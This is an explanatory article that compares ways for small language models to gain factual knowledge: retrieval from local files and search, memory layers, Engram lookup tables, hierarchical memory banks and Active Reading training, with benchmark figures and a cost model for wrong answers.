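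A local file can also supply facts. OpenBallast, a project that publishes compressed collections of facts for small models, reports that Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 12 billion parameters scored 61, 66 and 68 per cent on its questions unaided. When they could look facts up in its collection, all three scored 87 to 91 per cent. By the project's figures, the 2-billion-parameter model with a 470-megabyte file beat the 12-billion-parameter model without one, and the smaller model's rate of wrong answers on answerable questions fell from 24 to 7 per cent.

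The project made these measurements of its own product, using its own questions. If the questions were written to match the collection, the scores show how well a model uses a file that contains the answer, but give little evidence about facts the file lacks. OpenBallast also reports that looking facts up made models more likely to invent answers to questions that had none.

### The cognitive core

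Results like these support the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's idea of a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing it as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". Such a model would reason well, use tools and look up most facts.

The strongest argument for such a model is cost. Sean Goedecke argues in a blog post that adding a short summary from a search is several orders of magnitude cheaper than using a model that already knows the facts. A model that ran on a phone without draining the battery could also work continuously, sorting notifications or researching topics in the background. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) cites an earlier example, DeepMind's RETRO, which had 7.5 billion parameters and a large text database and performed about as well as GPT-3,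 which has 175 billion parameters. That comparison was on text prediction, and a database of similar text improves prediction more easily than it improves question answering.

Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, give a more formal argument for business tasks. In their design, a small model only turns a request into a structured query. A fixed procedure then applies the query to a database. If the database returns the right facts and the procedure is correct,

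Pr(wrong answer) ≤ Pr(the model extracts the wrong query)

A model that extracts the right query 95 per cent of the time therefore gives a wrong answer at most 5 per cent of the time, however few facts it has stored. The assumptions are reasonable for looking up an order in a company's records. They are much less reasonable for answering an open question from the web, where the model has to decide whether to search, find a good source and read it correctly. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it completes all three only about 73 per cent of the time.

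Stored knowledge helps with each of those steps. When Li asked who first produced liquid helium, Gemma 3 4B wrongly named Ramsay and Rayleigh. A model that is confident in a wrong answer has no cue to search for the right one. Jackson and colleagues add that a model has to understand acronyms and context to search efficiently. For example, a model that has not stored the link between "MTX" and the drug methotrexate may search for the wrong thing when asked about the side effects of MTX, and may not detect that the results concern something else.

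Small models search too little. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) found that on HotpotQA they used the search tool less often than larger versions of the same models, although they store fewer facts. A small model fine-tuned on a larger model's successful searches scored 47.9 per cent and made 1.89 searches per question, compared with 60.3 per cent and 3.02 searches for the larger model.

One likely reason is that the teacher often answered partly from memory. A student that copies this behaviour learns to skip a search even when it hasn't stored the fact. This is a version of the mismatch that may arise when a student trains on answers that rely on facts it hasn't stored. *Search, Do not Guess* proposes teaching small models to search every time.

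*Delegate or Pay* (2026) tests an agent that answers questions by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts. One model directs the search, and a second, smaller one reads the results and helps decide which links to follow. A 4-billion-parameter model was good enough for the second job. When other models replaced the original in directing the search, those with 27 billion parameters or more scored within 1.6 points of it, while one with 9 billion scored 4.1 points lower and one with 2 billion scored 18.7 points lower. The 27-billion-parameter model was still significantly worse than the much larger original, but a model more than twice the original's size did no better than the original.

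This suggests that a cognitive core is feasible but may need tens of billions of parameters rather than a few billion. But the experiment doesn't show why the smaller models did worse. They may have lacked background knowledge or simply planned less well. Goedecke thinks the main objection to a cognitive core is that reasoning itself may need a lot of background knowledge. If so, removing facts from a model will at some point also make it reason worse.

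### Costly errors

The best choice can change with the price of a mistake even when the questions stay the same. Adding the cost of searching to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, with its penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, gives a value for every 100 questions:

value = right answers − *k* × wrong answers − cost of searching

The figures for the three models without search come from Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results. GPT-5 at high effort gave about 39 right and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, Claude 4.1 Opus 36 and 31, and Claude 4.5 Haiku 16 and 22. The fourth option is an invented small model with search that gives 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The example deducts 0.4 points per question for the fees and waiting time of its searches, but ignores the other costs of running the models.

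| Option | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | **39** | 29 | 14 | −10 | −208 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | **30** | 20 | 5 | −120 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 12 | 5 | −6 | −93 |
| Small model with search | 30 | 28 | **25** | **20** | −20 |

GPT-5 is the best choice when the penalty for a mistake is close to zero, because it gives the most right answers for the money. Opus becomes the best choice at a penalty of about 0.16, and the small model with search at about 0.28. Above a penalty of 3, every option does more harm than good, so a person should check the answers or the model should abstain far more often.

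Haiku is never the best option here, but its tendency to abstain could still be useful. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate suit tool use, because they can abstain from questions they cannot answer. A system that searched only when Haiku abstained would avoid many searches, but it would still give the 22 wrong answers that Haiku gives without searching.

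Newer models can change the result of this calculation. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions on the current version of the test. It would therefore beat the small model with search at every penalty in the table, though its value would also fall below zero at a penalty of about 6.6. This comparison is rough because the two versions of the test differ and a large model costs more to run. Still, better recall in large models makes search less necessary for many questions that needed it a year ago.

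### More storage with little extra computation

Adding parameters is another way, besides search, to give a model more facts. In a dense model, every additional parameter adds computation to every token. Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between parameter count and computation, and several newer designs weaken it further by adding large tables of parameters from which the model reads only a few entries at a time.

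A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a table of keys and values learned in training. For each token, the layer compares a query with the keys, picks the closest ones and returns a weighted sum of their values. Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow, so *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) splits every key into two halves. 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves make 1,048,576 keys, but the layer needs only 2,048 comparisons to find the best halves. It then adds the two halves' scores for each pair of these to find the closest full keys.

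In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) added memory layers to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The TriviaQA scores in the table include partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 32.6 | 7.8 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 31.5 | 8.1 |
| Memory layers, 1 million values | 3.4 billion | 42.9 | 13.7 |
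| Memory layers, 16 million values | 35.6 billion | 58.7 | 20.1 |
| Memory layers, 64 million values | 138.7 billion | 62.1 | 20.8 |
| Llama 2 7B (dense) | 7 billion | 64.0 | 25.1 |

The largest version nearly matched Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA with a tenth of the training computation and half as much text, but it needed about 20 times as many parameters. Memory layers therefore save computation but require more storage, so they would be a poor choice for a device with little space. They also depend heavily on how fast a chip can read memory, and Berges and colleagues say that making them efficient enough for large products would take substantial engineering.

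*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which looks up entries by the text itself. At each position, it uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens, such as the end of "Princess of Wales", into row numbers in large tables. Different phrases can share a row, and the same phrase can mean different things, so a learned gate compares the retrieved entry with the model's current internal state. The gate gives the entry a weight between 0 and 1 before the model adds it to the computation.

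Cheng and colleagues replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer of a mixture-of-experts model with Engram tables. To make the comparison fair, they kept the total at 26.7 billion parameters and the active count at 3.8 billion. Scores rose only from 48.8 to 50.7 per cent on TriviaQA and from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA, but from 50.9 to 55.9 on the BBH reasoning test. The small gains in recall are about what one would expect if total parameters set the limit, since the total did not change. Cheng and colleagues think reasoning improved because the early layers no longer have to piece together familiar names and phrases.

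With Engram's tables switched off, the finished model kept only 29 per cent of its TriviaQA score but 81 to 93 per cent of its scores on reading comprehension, so it had stored much of its knowledge in the tables. The drop doesn't measure how much knowledge Engram adds, because the ordinary model of the same size recalled nearly as much without it.

Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows before the model needs them. The tables can then sit in ordinary memory instead of scarce graphics-chip memory. Adding a 100-billion-parameter table this way slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8 per cent. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving the tables into cheaper memory that several machines share.

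In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) at Apple add different parameters to a small model depending on the topic. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 broad clusters, then split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, continuing until there were four levels. A cluster can have its own block of parameters, which training adjusts only on documents in that cluster. When a question arrives, the system finds the matching clusters and adds their blocks to the small model, which is always in use. Training on unrelated subjects can't overwrite a block, which should help it retain rare facts.

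A model with 1.4 billion parameters fetched about 150 million more at a time from a memory bank of 21 billion. Its accuracy on the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned chemical elements rose from 17 to 83 per cent. That group has only about 24 elements. The gain partly reflects a weak starting point, since Llama 3.2 1B got 97 per cent across all the elements without a memory bank. On seven broader tests, the model averaged 54.9 per cent when it fetched blocks of parameters that matched the question, and 51.3 per cent when it used one general block for every question. Generating 40 tokens took about 5 per cent longer with the memory bank than without it.

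The memory bank also did better than simple retrieval from Wikipedia in a separate comparison, scoring 52.4 per cent against 49.2. The models tested had not been trained to follow instructions, so they were probably poor at using retrieved text. In a model with 410 million parameters, combining the two methods worked better than either alone. A memory bank can therefore complement search, but unlike a search engine, it contains only what was in its training text.

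### Training on a chosen body of facts

A developer who knows in advance which facts matter can also train a small model on them, though repeating the source documents is not very effective. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model first proposed ways to study each document, such as putting events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or linking new facts to familiar ones. It then used each method to write new training text.

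They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Every training method used the Wikipedia articles for those questions.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% |
| The articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| No extra training, but the article in the prompt | 65.9% |

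The small model could evidently store far more of these facts than it had learned from ordinary training. The best version of the method told the model to prepare for a trivia test, but a version without this hint still reached 63.3 per cent. Reading the articles can produce a higher score than the last row shows. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and instruction training scored 90.6 per cent with the articles in its prompt. Size also still mattered for recall, since a 70-billion-parameter model that trained on its own study material reached 77 per cent without the articles.

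These articles make up only about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many other articles, recall of the original facts fell sharply. Larger adjustments during training and a greater share of ordinary text restored recall, so the model had not run out of capacity.

The researchers then applied the method to all 6 million articles, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, scored 23.5 per cent on SimpleQA, up from 7.3. It beat Llama 3.1 405B (17.1 per cent) and nearly matched DeepSeek-V3 (24.9 per cent), which has more than 80 times as many parameters. WikiExpert has an advantage on SimpleQA because most of the questions draw on Wikipedia. On TriviaQA, it scored 68.5 per cent, below Llama 3.1 405B's 82.7.

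Active Reading is the best evidence so far that training can partly make up for a model's small size in factual recall. Search still does much better on SimpleQA questions. Jan-nano with web access answered more than four-fifths correctly, while WikiExpert, which was trained with Active Reading, answered fewer than a quarter. Training makes most sense when the facts rarely change and the model has to work offline or answer very quickly.

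### A selection procedure

1. Collect real questions from the task, including some that have no answer. Note which facts will be in the prompt, and decide what a wrong answer costs compared with the value of a right one.

2. Give a small model the correct document for each question. If it still answers badly, better search will not help, and the task needs a different or larger model.

3. Take the documents away and let the model search for itself. The drop in accuracy shows how much it loses by not searching, searching badly or choosing poor sources. A larger model may be worth using for this step alone.

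4. Repeat the test with reasoning on. Keep it on for closed-book questions only if the additional right answers are worth more than the additional wrong ones.

5. Run a large model on the same questions, with and without search, and compare all the options using the value formula, with the price of running each model included.

6. If search is too slow or unavailable, and the facts are stable, try training the small model on them. Test it on questions that played no part in producing the training text, and check that it has not become worse at abstaining.
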